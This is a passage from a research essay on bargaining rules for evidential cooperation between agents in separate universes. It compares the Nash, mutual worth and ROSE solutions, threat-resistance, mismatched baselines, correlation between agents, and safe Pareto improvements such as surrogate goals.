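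The rule also fails Ann and Ben, who do have a deal that benefits both, so a defender can't excuse this failure by saying that players without such a deal shouldn't use the rule. If all their options count equally, the variance is 27.2 for Ann's payoffs and 36.5 for Ben's, mainly because Ann's hostile option makes Ben's payoffs vary more. Rescaling then makes one unit for Ann count as much as 1.16 units for Ben, and the rule selects (15,5), which gives Ben less than the 6 he would get if they ignored each other. Without the hostile options, the variances are equal and every point from (15,5) to (5,15) is tied.

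A rule that uses no baseline can therefore still reward an agent for being able to hurt the other. This rule's choice also depends on how we count options. Suppose we remove the hostile options but count Ann's option of serving Ben's values as two options, because she has two ways of doing it. The variance of her payoffs is then slightly higher than his, and the rule selects (5,15).

Min-max normalisation sets each agent's worst attainable payoff to 0 and its best to 1. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets this scale in terms of what an agent would pay to take over the decisions from its nemesis, an agent with exactly opposite preferences. If nemeses controlled both universes, Ann's payoff could fall to −2 and Ben's to −5. This makes Ben's range wider than Ann's, so rescaling shrinks his utilities more, and the result is again (15,5).

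Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives a rule that normalises utilities and adds them up. Two of the axioms require that randomising over actions never leave an agent strictly better off or strictly worse off. The Nash solution conflicts with this idea because it can favour an even coin toss between (15,5) and (5,15) over either outcome. The axioms suit a single decision-maker, who gains nothing by tossing a coin between equally good options, but Ann and Ben are separate parties, and a coin toss is one way for them to share. Treutlein adds that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, so maximising a sum is no reason to prefer a rule.

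### Mutual worth

Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) proposes weights that reflect the agents' power. Each agent's utility is scaled to be 0 at the default point and 1 at the outcome it would choose if it also controlled the other's decisions. The agents then maximise the sum of these scaled utilities. Armstrong called this the mutual worth solution, because each agent's weight depends on what controlling the other would be worth to it.

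Armstrong's example pairs a galaxy-spanning republic with a slug that may own one leaf. The republic could gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, so the rule scales that gain up to a full unit and gives the republic's preferences an enormous weight. The slug could gain a whole galaxy, so the rule gives its preferences almost no weight.

The mutual worth solution may leave one side worse off than the default. On the normalised scale, for example, it prefers an outcome of (½, −¼) to the default because the sum is positive. Armstrong defends this by imagining an agent that does not know whom it will meet and is equally likely to be on either side of any situation. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides h, the agent can expect h. If mutual worth gives them x and y, the agent can expect (x + y)/2, which is at least h because mutual worth makes x + y as large as possible.

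Commenters on *Gains from trade* pointed out that the normalised units differ between situations. A payoff of ½ might be half a leaf in one and half a galaxy in another, so an agent cannot judge its prospects by averaging its payoffs. Armstrong replied that an agent with complicated values could face a situation and its mirror image at either scale, but acknowledged that settling this would require a proper prior over the players the agent might meet. In any case, as Treutlein argues, agents who expect to lose will not take part.

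The commenters also showed that if both sides value money linearly, and Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100, the rule gives everything to Bob, although there was nothing to gain from trade. If Alice had $1,100 and Bob had $1,000, she would receive everything. She would then refuse a windfall of $50 for herself and $250 for Bob, because it would make him the richer one. Armstrong accepted this as a feature of any rule that maximises a sum, but expected it to be rare because real values are seldom linear. The rule could also be limited to outcomes that are better than the default for both sides.

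Another commenter noticed that agents could gain by caring less about things they cannot affect. This is a serious problem for deals between universes. Suppose the default is (6,6) and Ann comes to care a tenth as much about what happens in Ben's universe. She would then gain 1 instead of 10 from controlling Ben, so her weight rises tenfold. Under the rule, she now serves only her own values, while Ben's help for her counts as much as before.

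In a follow-up post of 31 July 2013, *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)*, Armstrong also asked whether the rule could do without its default point. An agent's zero could be what it would get if the other agent's decisions were made by an "anti-agent", whose preferences are the opposite of the first agent's, or by a randomly selected agent. The title's mention of threats fits the anti-agent version, which brings back the worst-case baseline of (4,1). The random version resembles the prior-based baseline, but it also counts hostile options if the random agent might choose them.

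The table shows how many units for Ben equal one unit for Ann under each rule. The random agent picks each of the four options equally often.

| Rule | Weight of a unit for Ann |
|---|---|
| Equal variance | 1.16 |
| Min-max | 1.17 |
| Mutual worth, default (6,6) | 1.00 |
| Mutual worth, default (5,1) | 1.36 |
| Mutual worth, anti-agent | 1.25 |
| Mutual worth, random agent | 1.11 |

Any weight between 1 and 5 leads to (15,5), but a weight of exactly 1 does not determine the outcome. Changing the baseline from (6,6) to (5,1) reduces Ben's share by 2 units under the Nash solution. Under mutual worth, the same change breaks a tie and gives Ben the tied outcome that is worst for him.

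### ROSE when only one side can act

Diffractor wanted a rule that, unlike the CoCo value, does not encourage players to invent ways of hurting each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* first suggests falling back on a correlated equilibrium, in which the players share a source of randomness and neither gains by departing from its instructions. But many games have a range of these equilibria, and the post offers no principled way to choose one.

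The ROSE value starts from a simpler case, in which only one side can act and the other can only pay. Suppose Ann has no options of her own but can pay Ben in a unit that both value equally. Ben can choose among (0,6), (5,5), (10,0) and (−2,3), with Ann's payoff first. Left alone, he would choose (0,6). The largest total is 10, which he could produce by choosing (5,5) or (10,0). Under the ROSE value, Ann pays him just enough to make one of those choices worth his while, so he gets 6 and she gets 4.

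Diffractor shows that this is the only answer consistent with five axioms:

- Each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
- The players never leave possible gains unused.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- Ben never loses by having more options.
- Threat-resistance: giving Ben free buttons that destroy Ann's utility changes nothing.

The proof begins with a case in which Ben has a button that produces (4,6) and keeps only those of his original options that give Ann at least 4, namely (5,5) and (10,0). Ann then gets at least 4 whatever Ben does, and Ben can guarantee himself 6. The total cannot exceed 10, so Ann must get exactly 4 and Ben exactly 6.

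Next, Ben gains the power to destroy any amount of Ann's utility or his own. By threat-resistance, the split stays the same. He then gets back his missing options, (0,6) and (−2,3). These add nothing, because he could already press the button and then destroy 4 units of Ann's utility to produce (0,6), or 6 of hers and 3 of his own to produce (−2,3).

Finally, Ben loses the button and the power to destroy, which leaves him with his original four options. He has lost options, so he cannot get more than 6. He can still guarantee himself 6 by serving his own values, so he gets exactly 6 and Ann gets 4.

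The fourth axiom is a limited version of one that Diffractor rejects for games in general, using the example of the driver without a steering wheel. That objection doesn't apply when Ann can only pay Ben, because she can't turn his new options against him.

### ROSE when both sides can act

If both sides can act, Diffractor imagines that one of them has the initiative. Suppose Ann does. She commits to an action, and Ben would respond by doing whatever is best for himself. She can instead pay him just enough to choose the response with the largest total. Her extractable surplus is the most she can get in this way:

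For each of Ann's actions, we find the largest total given that action and subtract the most Ben could get for himself given the same action. E(Ann) is the largest of these differences.

Ben then offers to let her keep that amount if she will do her part in producing the largest total overall, and he keeps the rest. If M is the largest total, Ann gets E(Ann) when she has the initiative and M − E(Ben) when Ben has it. The ROSE value is the average of the two:

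Ann gets (M + E(Ann) − E(Ben))/2, and Ben gets (M − E(Ann) + E(Ben))/2.

The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With more than two players, the formula averages over every order in which they could take the initiative.

Ann's extractable surplus is 10. If she serves her own values, the largest total is 6 + 10 = 16, and Ben could get 6 for himself, which leaves her 10. If she is hostile, the largest total is 5 − 5 + 10 = 10, and Ben could get only 1, which leaves her 9. The 5 units of harm to Ben lower both the total and his best payoff, so they cancel out, and the only net effect is the 1 unit Ann loses by being hostile. Ben's extractable surplus is also 10, so with M = 20 they get 10 each, with or without the hostile options.

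With additive values, the formula gives each agent the most it can produce for itself, plus the difference between the largest total the other agent can produce and the most the other can produce for itself. Ann gets 6 + 4 = 10, because she can produce 6 for herself, and Ben can produce a total of 10 but at most 6 for himself. It makes no difference who has the initiative, because the two extractable surpluses add up to M.

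The ROSE value handles several cases that caused trouble for the selfish baseline. If Ben slightly prefers the harmful option (−4, 6.01), Ann gets 9.99 instead of 7.995, so a small change in his tastes no longer makes her share jump. If his selfish option is instead the music that Ann also enjoys, they still get 10 each. If a civilisation changes its descendants to enjoy Ann's hostile option, making it worth (6.01, −5), its share rises to only 10.01.

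### Who should benefit from an agent's usefulness?

Under the same formula, Ann gains nothing by harming Ben, but she also gains nothing by becoming more useful to him. Suppose her compromise option is worth (5,25) instead of (5,5), perhaps because her universe is well suited to making something Ben wants. If they could pay each other, the largest total would rise from 20 to 40. The Nash solution from the selfish baseline would give them 20 each, while the ROSE value would still give Ann 10 and would give Ben 30.

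One reader of Diffractor's proposal raised the same problem using the example of a baker who has already made some bread and will throw it away unless Alice buys it, so she has to pay only one cent. If the baker phones her before buying a dollar's worth of ingredients, she has to pay $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want the bread, and she pays only when she does, the price is $2.02, although the baker's expected profit is still one cent.

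If the bread is worth $5 to Alice, the Nash solution would set a price of $2.50 after the baking and $3 before it. Diffractor's version of ROSE for bargaining problems would also split the gain equally, so a widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer would sell for $9. In a bargaining problem, both sides must agree to the sale, whereas in the baker's case, handing over the bread is something the baker does alone. Ann and Ben also act alone, so the less generous version, from the baker's case, seems to fit them better.

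Ann and Ben also cannot make payments, which doesn't matter in the original example because they can reach (10,10) without any. For the general case, Diffractor takes a point on the frontier, uses the trade-off between the agents' payoffs there as an exchange rate, and calculates the ROSE value at that rate. Diffractor looks for a point where this calculation returns that same point.

### A baseline that only limits demands

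In the bargaining version, the baseline limits what each side may ask for. Let m(Ann) be the most Ann could get without pushing Ben below his baseline, and m(Ben) the most Ben could get without pushing Ann below hers. A ROSE point is an outcome where both fall short of these limits by the same amount, measured at that point's exchange rate. On the middle stretch of Ann and Ben's frontier, payoffs trade one for one, so Ann gets (20 + m(Ann) − m(Ben))/2.

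| Baseline | Ann's limit | Ben's limit | Ann's share under ROSE | Ann's share under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (6,6) | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-case (4,1) | 15.8 | 15.2 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Threat point (5,1) | 15.8 | 15 | 10.4 | 12 |
| Prior-based (7,5) | 15 | 13 | 11 | 11 |

The split is only partly independent of the baseline. Lowering Ben's baseline from 6 to 5 lets Ann ask for one more unit, because payoffs trade one for one there. Lowering it another five units, from 5 to 0, lets her ask for only one more, because the frontier is much steeper beyond (15,5). Lowering it below 0 has no effect, since she can already ask for 16, the most she can get from any outcome. The prior-based baseline lies within the range where payoffs trade one for one, which is why ROSE and Nash agree about it.

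This limits what threats can achieve. Starting from (6,6), Ann could raise her share by at most 1, however low she pushed Ben's baseline. Under the worst-case baseline, Ben's weapon lowered Ann's guaranteed payoff to −94 and won him everything. Here it would leave her with 9.9.

The rule also has an interpretation that uses a fallback. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* discusses how to deal with someone whose idea of fairness differs from yours. If you think $100 should be split equally and someone offers you $40, you can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other person then expects slightly less than $50, so they gain nothing by making the unfair offer.

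Diffractor applies this to two agents who each have a self-serving idea of what is fair. From the baseline (5,1), Ann asks for 15.8, which would leave Ben 4.2, and Ben asks for 15, which would leave Ann 5. Their fallback is then (5,4.2), and splitting the remaining 10.8 equally gives Ann 10.4 and Ben 9.6. On this reading, ROSE still has a disagreement point, but calculates it from what each side could ask for rather than from the harm each could do.

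Nalebuff (2019) compares rules that give both sides equal gains over the disagreement point with rules that require equal sacrifices from their ideal outcomes. Arguments for either kind of rule can be adapted to support the other, except that talks can end at the disagreement point, while the two sides usually can't both have their ideal outcomes. That difference matters less for Ann and Ben because they have no talks to end.

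Equal sacrifice may also discourage investment in threats. In a 2002 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Syropoulos and colleagues modelled agents who can spend resources on "guns" to improve their threat payoffs, which leaves less to divide. When the agents were symmetric, everyone did best under the equal-sacrifice solution, which depends least on the threat point of the bargaining solutions they compared. ROSE differs from that solution because it sets its own exchange rate, but it may discourage such spending for the same reason.

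### Comparison with a coin toss

Diffractor also compares ROSE with the random-dictator point, the expected result of tossing a coin to decide which agent gets their favourite outcome among those that leave the other no worse off than the baseline. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both agents as this toss. From the baseline (5,1), Ann's favourite such outcome is (15.8,1) and Ben's is (5,15), so the toss is worth 10.4 to Ann and 8 to Ben. ROSE gives Ann 10.4 and Ben 9.6.

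The Nash solution can be worse than the toss for one side. Suppose Ann's hostile option is (5,−21), which lowers the threat point to (5,−15). The favourites are now (16,0) and (5,15), and the toss is worth (10.5,7.5). The Nash solution is (15,5), so Ben prefers the toss. ROSE gives (10.5,9.5).

The coin toss also gives nobody a reason to lie, because each agent wants its true favourite if it wins. Bargaining rules are much easier to exploit. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that a player who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or mutual worth solution pick any single outcome that the rule would count as an improvement on the default. The player only has to claim to dislike all the alternatives so much that the rule excludes them. If both players do this, they usually end up at the default.

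Ann can't tell Ben anything about her preferences, true or false, so she could exploit a rule in this way only if he predicted them wrongly or she changed what she actually wanted. Armstrong showed earlier that, under a few assumptions, someone can gain by lying under any rule that always picks an efficient outcome, which suggests that ROSE does not avoid the problem.

### Several answers, or perhaps none

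Some bargaining problems have more than one ROSE point, because the exchange rate varies along the frontier. This happens in the earlier example where Ann's compromise option is worth (5,25), if payments are ruled out. From the baseline (6,6), Ann's limit is 15.76 and Ben's is 30.8, and there are three ROSE points: about (12.5,27.5), (15,25) and (15.3,18.4). Ann prefers the last and Ben the first, so they still have to bargain over which one to use.

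Diffractor suggests treating the choice between ROSE points as a new bargaining problem and applying the rule again. The agents could first guarantee each other the lowest payoff each would get at any of the three points, which is about (12.5,18.4) here. With that as the new baseline, there are again three ROSE points, but Ann's payoffs now range only from 13.9 to 15.1. Further rounds bring all three closer to (15,25). Ann and Ben could each do this calculation alone. Diffractor has not proved that the method works in general, and is unsure what the fallback should be if a round fails.

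Other games without payments might have no solution. Diffractor proved that a solution exists under any rule that meets certain conditions, but ROSE fails one of them. Under that condition, a player whose utility has zero weight must still receive something if it can benefit others. Under ROSE, the others give such a player only the minimum needed to secure its help, and that minimum falls to zero as the weight does. Diffractor expects a modified proof to work.

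The extension to many players was also difficult. Diffractor's first version averaged the results over every way of dividing the players into two teams. It failed in a game where a shared house contains a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar into it. The bomb is a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it does not. Each team would rather have the other team pay the bomb, so the bomb lowers the value of almost any team it joins. This version gave the bomb an average close to −1, although it could guarantee itself 0 by exploding. Averaging over orders of initiative instead gives every player at least its guaranteed payoff.

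Even so, a group may do better by leaving. In Treutlein's example, two agents can pursue a shared goal at a third's expense. If the agents could pay each other, the ROSE value would be (7.5, 7.5, 14), but the first two could get 8 each by themselves.

### Conditional threats

Threat-resistance covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. The buttons can be arbitrarily powerful, and one player's can be stronger than the other's. But threat-resistance does not cover threats that punish only some responses. The following game, in which the players can pay each other, shows the difference. Ann's payoff comes first.

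| | Ben works for himself | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves him alone | (0,10) | (6,2) |
| Ann punishes work | (0,0) | (6,2) |

If Ann can only leave Ben alone, her extractable surplus is 0, because his best choice for himself already produces the largest total. Ben's is 10, so the ROSE value is (0,10). A button that took 1,000 from him whatever he did would not change this. But if Ann can punish him only when he works, his best response is to give way and get 2. The largest total is then 8, so she can extract 6, and the ROSE value becomes (3,7).

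Making the punishment worse would not help Ann further. If Ben lost 1,000 by working, his best response would still be worth 2 to him, and she would still extract 6. Her gain from a conditional threat is therefore proportional to what she can get when Ben gives in, while under the CoCo value the gain from a threat can be proportional to the harm. Diffractor expects that if both players had every possible threat of this kind, the result would be roughly the random-dictator point, which would make ROSE's bargaining version useful again.

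It isn't obvious that a rule should resist all such threats. As one reader pointed out, someone who would defend their gold against a thief also makes one of the thief's options worse. Conditional threats are also hard to tell apart from conditional rewards.

Agents with additive values cannot make a conditional threat with a single act. Whatever Ann does in her universe changes Ben's payoff by the same amount whichever option he picks, as an unconditional button would. In Treutlein's model of ECL, each agent makes one choice, so neither Ann nor Ben can gain under ROSE from a hostile option that also lowers their own payoff.

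This protection disappears if the agents choose policies that respond to predictions. Ann could plan to be hostile unless she predicts that Ben will serve her values, so that the harm depends on what he does. Suppose the agent with the initiative can choose such a policy, while the other chooses a single act. Ben could get 1 by defying Ann, so she can demand that he serve only her values, and in return she does just enough for him to leave him with 1. This gets her 15.8. Likewise, Ben can get 15.2 by leaving Ann with the 4 she could get by defying him. The average gives Ann 10.3, the same as the bargaining version gives her from the worst-case baseline. Without the hostile options, each could extract 14 and they would get 10 each.

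Ann thus gains 0.3 from conditional threats, compared with 2 in Nash's threat game. A more destructive option would not help her much, because she can never extract more than 16, and extracting 16 would raise her share to 10.4.

The calculation lets only one agent choose a policy. If Ben could choose one too, Ann could respond with a policy about his policies, and so on. Diffractor stops this regress at the lowest level, where one side acts and the other does what is best for itself in response. At higher levels, each side does best by threatening to hurt the other unless it gives in. Stopping at the lowest level is reasonable for agents who know only that they reason alike, but harder to justify for agents who can simulate each other's policies.

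In later comments, Diffractor reported a new rule that was meant to resist conditional threats, then found that it did not. Diffractor wrote that a second candidate "provably evades the conditional-threat issue" but still needed a lot of work, and did not explain in the comments how it divides the gains.

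## What happens if the two sides assume different baselines?

Ann and Ben have no way to check that they are using the same baseline. Ann might measure gains from the threat point, (5,1), and conclude that she should get 12 and Ben 8. Ben might measure them from the selfish baseline, (6,6), and conclude that each should get 10. They would then expect 22 units between them when there are only 20. Even if they chose the same kind of baseline, they could calculate it differently because they lack a common prior.

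The result depends on whether the two sides can predict each other. Agents who rely only on similar reasoning, as in ECL, each calculate a deal and carry out their part of it, and the two parts may not fit together. Agents who can simulate each other may do their part only if the other's part meets their demand, so different baselines can leave them with no deal.

### Why different weights waste gains

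Choosing a deal amounts to choosing how much weight to give each agent's payoff, so agents who assume different baselines usually maximise different weighted sums. Treutlein proves two results for agents with additive values. If all agents maximise the same sum, with a positive weight on each agent's payoff, the combined outcome is efficient. If two agents weight the payoffs in different proportions and each agent's own frontier is a smooth curve, the outcome is inefficient.

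The second result holds because different weights make a mutually beneficial swap possible. An agent who maximises a weighted sum moves along its own frontier until the rate at which it can exchange one payoff for another matches its weights. Suppose one agent has stopped where it could give Ben 2 units for each unit it takes from Ann, and another has stopped where it could give Ann 1 unit for each unit it takes from Ben. If the first takes 1 unit from Ann and the second takes 1.5 from Ben, Ann and Ben each gain half a unit. Such swaps remain possible until the two rates are equal.

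Treutlein expects slightly different weights to do no harm where the frontiers have kinks, as Ann and Ben's do. Each of them compromises whenever they weight their own payoff between one and five times as heavily as the other's. Both could therefore weight their own payoff three times as heavily and still reach (10,10), which is efficient.

The disagreement about baselines can be equally harmless here. Ann can aim for (12,8) by compromising and relying on Ben to contribute (7,3), a mixture of (5,5) and (10,0). Ben aims for (10,10), so he compromises too. Ann gets 2 less than she expected, but they waste nothing.

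### Alice and Bob's resources

Another of Treutlein's examples has smooth frontiers. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either agent's goals. Alice gets one unit of value for each unit spent on her goals. Bob's returns diminish, so creating x units of value for him in one universe takes x²/2 units of resources. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

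In each universe, creating one more unit of value for Bob takes resources equal to the number of units already created for him there. An efficient deal therefore creates the same amount for him in both universes, since otherwise the two sides could save resources by shifting production to the universe that had created less. With the selfish baseline, the Nash solution creates 1.92 units for him in each universe, and the payoffs are about (11.31, 3.84).

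Suppose Alice assumes Bob's no-deal payoff is 0, while Bob assumes Alice's is 5. Each calculates the Nash solution and carries out their own part.

| | Baseline | Expected deal | Value created for Bob in own universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (10, 0) | (13.33, 2.58) | 1.29 |
| Bob | (5, 3.16) | (9.11, 4.85) | 2.43 |

The payoffs are about (11.22, 3.72). Both agents still do better than if they had ignored each other, but both do worse than with the shared selfish baseline. If both had expected this outcome, it would be a dependency equilibrium, but each expected something much better.

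They could have raised Alice's payoff to 11.54 without lowering Bob's by creating the same total value for him in equal amounts. The waste, 0.32, is a quarter of the square of the difference between 1.29 and 2.43. Halving the disagreement would therefore remove three quarters of the waste. If the agents ignored each other, the waste by the same measure would be 2.5, so even this rather large disagreement causes only about an eighth as much.

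Generosity can be just as wasteful. If Alice created 2.43 units for Bob and he created only 1.29 for himself, the payoffs would again be (11.22, 3.72). The loss occurs because the two agents use different weights, regardless of which agent those weights favour.

A shared baseline can also leave one agent worse off than a mismatch would. If both used Bob's baseline, the outcome would be efficient, but Alice would get 9.11, less than the 10 she gets by ignoring him. If both used Alice's, Bob would get 2.58, less than the 3.16 he gets by ignoring her. Each therefore prefers the mismatch to adopting the other's baseline, so wanting to avoid waste gives neither a reason to switch.

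### Does a self-serving baseline defeat itself?

Alice and Bob each have an incentive to choose a baseline that favours them. The table gives their payoffs, Alice's first, depending on whether each uses the selfish baseline or the self-serving one from the example.

| | Bob uses the selfish baseline | Bob uses the self-serving one |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the selfish baseline | (11.31, 3.84) | (10.21, 4.35) |
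| Alice uses the self-serving one | (12.32, 3.21) | (11.22, 3.72) |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and agents who reason alike might avoid it for the same reason that they cooperate at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* makes this argument about rules of thumb for ECL, which it calls by its older name, multiverse-wide superrationality. Agents with common values might favour the rule "do whatever helps the most value systems", while those with rare values might prefer "make sure that nobody loses". If each agent picks a rule based on its own position, it should expect the others to do the same, and they then lose the gains of a common rule. The essay calls following a different rule from the one you think you follow "superrationalizing".

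What Ann can infer about Ben from her own choice therefore depends on why she made it. If she adopts the threat point because she finds Nash's axioms persuasive, she can hope that Ben does too, in which case they will both carry out the deal at (12,8). If she adopts it because it gives her 12, she should expect Ben to look for a baseline that suits him. An agent may find it hard to tell which reason it acted on.

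Even when the reason is clear, the argument works only if the two sides' choices are very strongly correlated. Alice keeps resources worth 1.01 to her by switching to the self-serving baseline, but she loses 1.10 if Bob switches too. Switching is a bad idea for her only if it raises the probability that Bob switches by more than 92 percentage points. Bob gains 0.51 by switching and loses 0.63 if Alice does, so his threshold is 80 points.

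A slight bias is even harder to deter. When both agents bias their baselines slightly, they waste almost nothing, because the waste depends on the square of their disagreement. Neither agent therefore has much reason to fear the other doing the same.

### Correlation with one's own kind

In a large universe, many agents may share Alice's values and many others may share Bob's. Alice's choice is then evidence about both groups. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when a deal between two such groups is worthwhile for both.

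Suppose one group wants only paperclips and can make 6 staples with the resources it needs to make one paperclip. The other wants only staples and can make one paperclip with the resources it needs to make one staple. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability of cooperation by 10 percentage points in the other group and 20 in its own, Finnveden's test multiplies the groups' efficiency at helping each other, 6 × 1, by (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2). The result is 1.5, and a deal is possible because it exceeds 1. If the increase within each group were 30 percentage points, the result would be 0.67, and no deal would benefit both. Stronger correlation within an agent's own group makes cooperation less attractive because more agents who share its values give up resources.

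The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob if equally many agents are in each position. When Alice uses the baseline that favours her, some agents like her do the same, which helps her, and some agents like Bob use the baseline that favours them, which hurts her. Her choice is self-defeating only if her correlation with agents like Bob is at least 92 per cent as strong as her correlation with agents like herself. For Bob, the threshold is 80 per cent.

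Agents need a weaker correlation to join the shared deal, instead of serving their own values, than to stay honest about how to divide the gains. Alice does better by joining if the ratio is above 59 per cent, and Bob does if it is above 65 per cent. At 70 per cent, both have reason to cooperate, but both also have reason to bias the baseline.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the ratio could be well below any of these figures. DiGiovanni's doubt is mainly about humans and early AI systems, but he thinks it probably applies to superintelligent ones too.

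Jim, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives one reason to expect this. Two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing information and compatible evidence. A small difference in mood, or in who presents an argument, could break the link. Agents who meet all three conditions probably do so because they have a common origin, which tends to produce common values too. Jim concludes that an agent's counterparts will mostly either share its values or have values it can't predict. Jim wrote this in 2023 and no longer agrees with all of it.

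On the other hand, an agent can follow evidential decision theory whatever it values, and very different minds might reach the same conclusion from the same short argument. This makes it more plausible that agents could agree on a simple rule such as the Nash solution. It helps less with the choice of baseline, because Alice's reasons for favouring one baseline come partly from her values and resources, which Bob doesn't share.

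Finnveden suggests making the shared decision more abstract. Each agent would adopt a procedure that looks for a joint plan that everyone expects to gain from, preferring plans that are fair and easy for others to find. Since the argument for this procedure doesn't depend on anyone's particular situation, the agents' decisions to follow it could be strongly correlated. But each agent would still have to estimate what the others believe, and Finnveden asks whether the scheme works when these estimates are "wild guesses".

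### Nobody can check the correlation

The two sides' estimates may differ, with no fact to settle which is right. If Alice believes that her restraint would make Bob's restraint 95 percentage points more likely, she is comparing two cases, only one of which will occur. She might improve her general predictions by observing many other agents, but she will never find out what Bob would have done if her reasoning had come out differently, because her reasoning could in fact produce only one result.

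Two agents could therefore agree about everything either can check and still disagree about how strongly their decisions are linked. Suppose Bob puts the link at 95 points and uses the selfish baseline, while Alice puts it at 50 and uses the self-serving one. Alice gets 12.32 and Bob gets 3.21, barely more than if he had ignored her. Neither discovers a mistake, so agents like Bob could repeatedly get this result without revising their estimates.

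In this example, Alice's low estimate of such links gets her more than Bob's high estimate gets him. This counts against the argument that agents who underestimate the links miss out on gains and so have a reason to change how they estimate.

### Accepting unfair splits just rarely enough

Mutual prediction would remove some of this uncertainty, but it can also make a disagreement more damaging. If Ann does her part only when she predicts that she will get 12, and Ben only when he predicts that he will get 10, they make no deal and end up at (6,6), or at (5,1) if Ann also carries out her threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda describes a similar danger, that two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either could verify what the other had done.

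The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* points out that a programmed bargainer can make its demands conditional on information about the other side's program. But a program that drops its demand whenever the other side insists gives every other agent a reason to insist.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* offers a middle course, which is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than in the deal you think fair. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. The players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. If one player insists on defecting once while the other always cooperates, the payoffs are 14 and 9, and Yudkowsky thinks the second player should refuse.

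But suppose the first player sincerely believes that the fair payoffs are 13 for itself and 11 for the other. They could still settle on 11 and 10. The second player thinks the first deserved 12, so the first has gained nothing by its unusual view of fairness. The first player can say the same about the second, who gets 10 instead of the 11 that the first considers fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

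The earlier example of a $100 split illustrated Yudkowsky's later version, which uses chance. In general, let f be what the other side would get from the split you consider fair, D what it demands, and d what it gets if you refuse. To keep the demand from paying, you accept with a probability slightly below

(f − d)/(D − d).

If Ann demands 12, Ben thinks she should get 10, and a refusal would leave both with 6, Ben accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time. He gets about 7.3 on average, compared with 6 if he always refused. If Ann would respond to a refusal with hostility, he accepts slightly less than five sevenths of the time and gets about 6 on average, compared with 1 if he always refused.

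Ben doesn't have to decide whether Ann is sincere, and rescaling her utilities doesn't change the probability. But he has to know her no-deal payoff, so the baseline still matters, both as a prediction of what would happen after a refusal and in Ben's own view of what is fair. If Ann really won't settle for less than 12, the rule also loses a large fraction of the possible deals.

The rule can deter Ann only if Ben knows what she demands and she knows how he will respond. Yudkowsky's post assumes that the players know each other's source code. Between sealed universes, Ann would also have to predict the result of Ben's random draw. If he rolled a private die and the result was to refuse, she might already have compromised, and he would get 5 from her and 6 from serving his own values. He would gain by refusing, so refusing would become a way to cheat. They could avoid this by basing the draw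 on something both can calculate, such as a distant digit of π.

Under ECL alone, Ben can't respond to Ann's individual demand. He could reduce his contribution because he expects agents like her to be greedy, but that would deter Ann only if she took her own greed as evidence about how much he contributes.

### Making disagreement less destructive

Ann and Ben could also leave their dispute unresolved and agree on a less harmful outcome in case their demands clash. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed this approach in 2022. The agents don't need a common idea of fairness, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda emphasises, so they don't need a common baseline either.

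One such improvement is a surrogate goal. Suppose Ben commits himself to respond to some harmless act by Ann, such as printing a particular number, as he would respond to her hostile option. If the harmless act lowers Ann's payoff by 0.9 and hostility lowers it by 1, she will threaten the harmless act instead. Ben is as likely to give in as before, and when the deal fails they get (5.1, 6) instead of (5, 1). The split is no fairer, though. Ann still gets 12 when Ben gives in, and she may be able to demand slightly more because carrying out her threat now lowers her payoff by less.

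The agenda's other main example is a renegotiation program, which first bargains as it would have anyway. If the demands clash and the other side is also running a renegotiation program, each proposes a replacement for the resulting conflict, and they adopt it if their proposals match. In the agenda's illustration, two AI systems demand 50 and 80 per cent of the influence over a successor's values. After renegotiating, they still fight for control, but without the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have triggered.

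The proposals have to match, so the agents must now choose among the possible improvements. Both would gain by moving from (5,1) to (6,6), (10,10) or (12,8), but they would disagree about which is best.

In 2024, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé showed how agents that can make conditional commitments can limit the damage. They give conditions under which each agent prefers to use the same improvement and no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If Ann demands (12,8) and Ben demands (10,10), conceding would give Ann 10 and Ben 8. The improvement therefore guarantees them at least (10,8), even if they would otherwise have ended up with (5,1).

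In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong had suggested the same point, where each side gets the share the other considers fair for it. Another commenter objected that an agent's demand then has no effect on its own payoff, so the agent has no reason to be moderate. If Ann demanded (15,5) instead, she would still be sure of 10, but Ben would be sure of only 5. If he responded by demanding (5,15), the guarantee would fall to (5,5), which is worse for both than ignoring each other.

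The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a problem of moral hazard, like that of insured people who take more risks. Ben should take part only if doing so doesn't encourage Ann to demand more. This could mean that Ann's demands must be the same whether or not Ben takes part, or that they must be the same whether or not she expects him to. The second condition may require an agent to adopt a surrogate goal before it settles its demands, while it still has something to lose from a clash. The Center's agenda leaves open which condition is needed.

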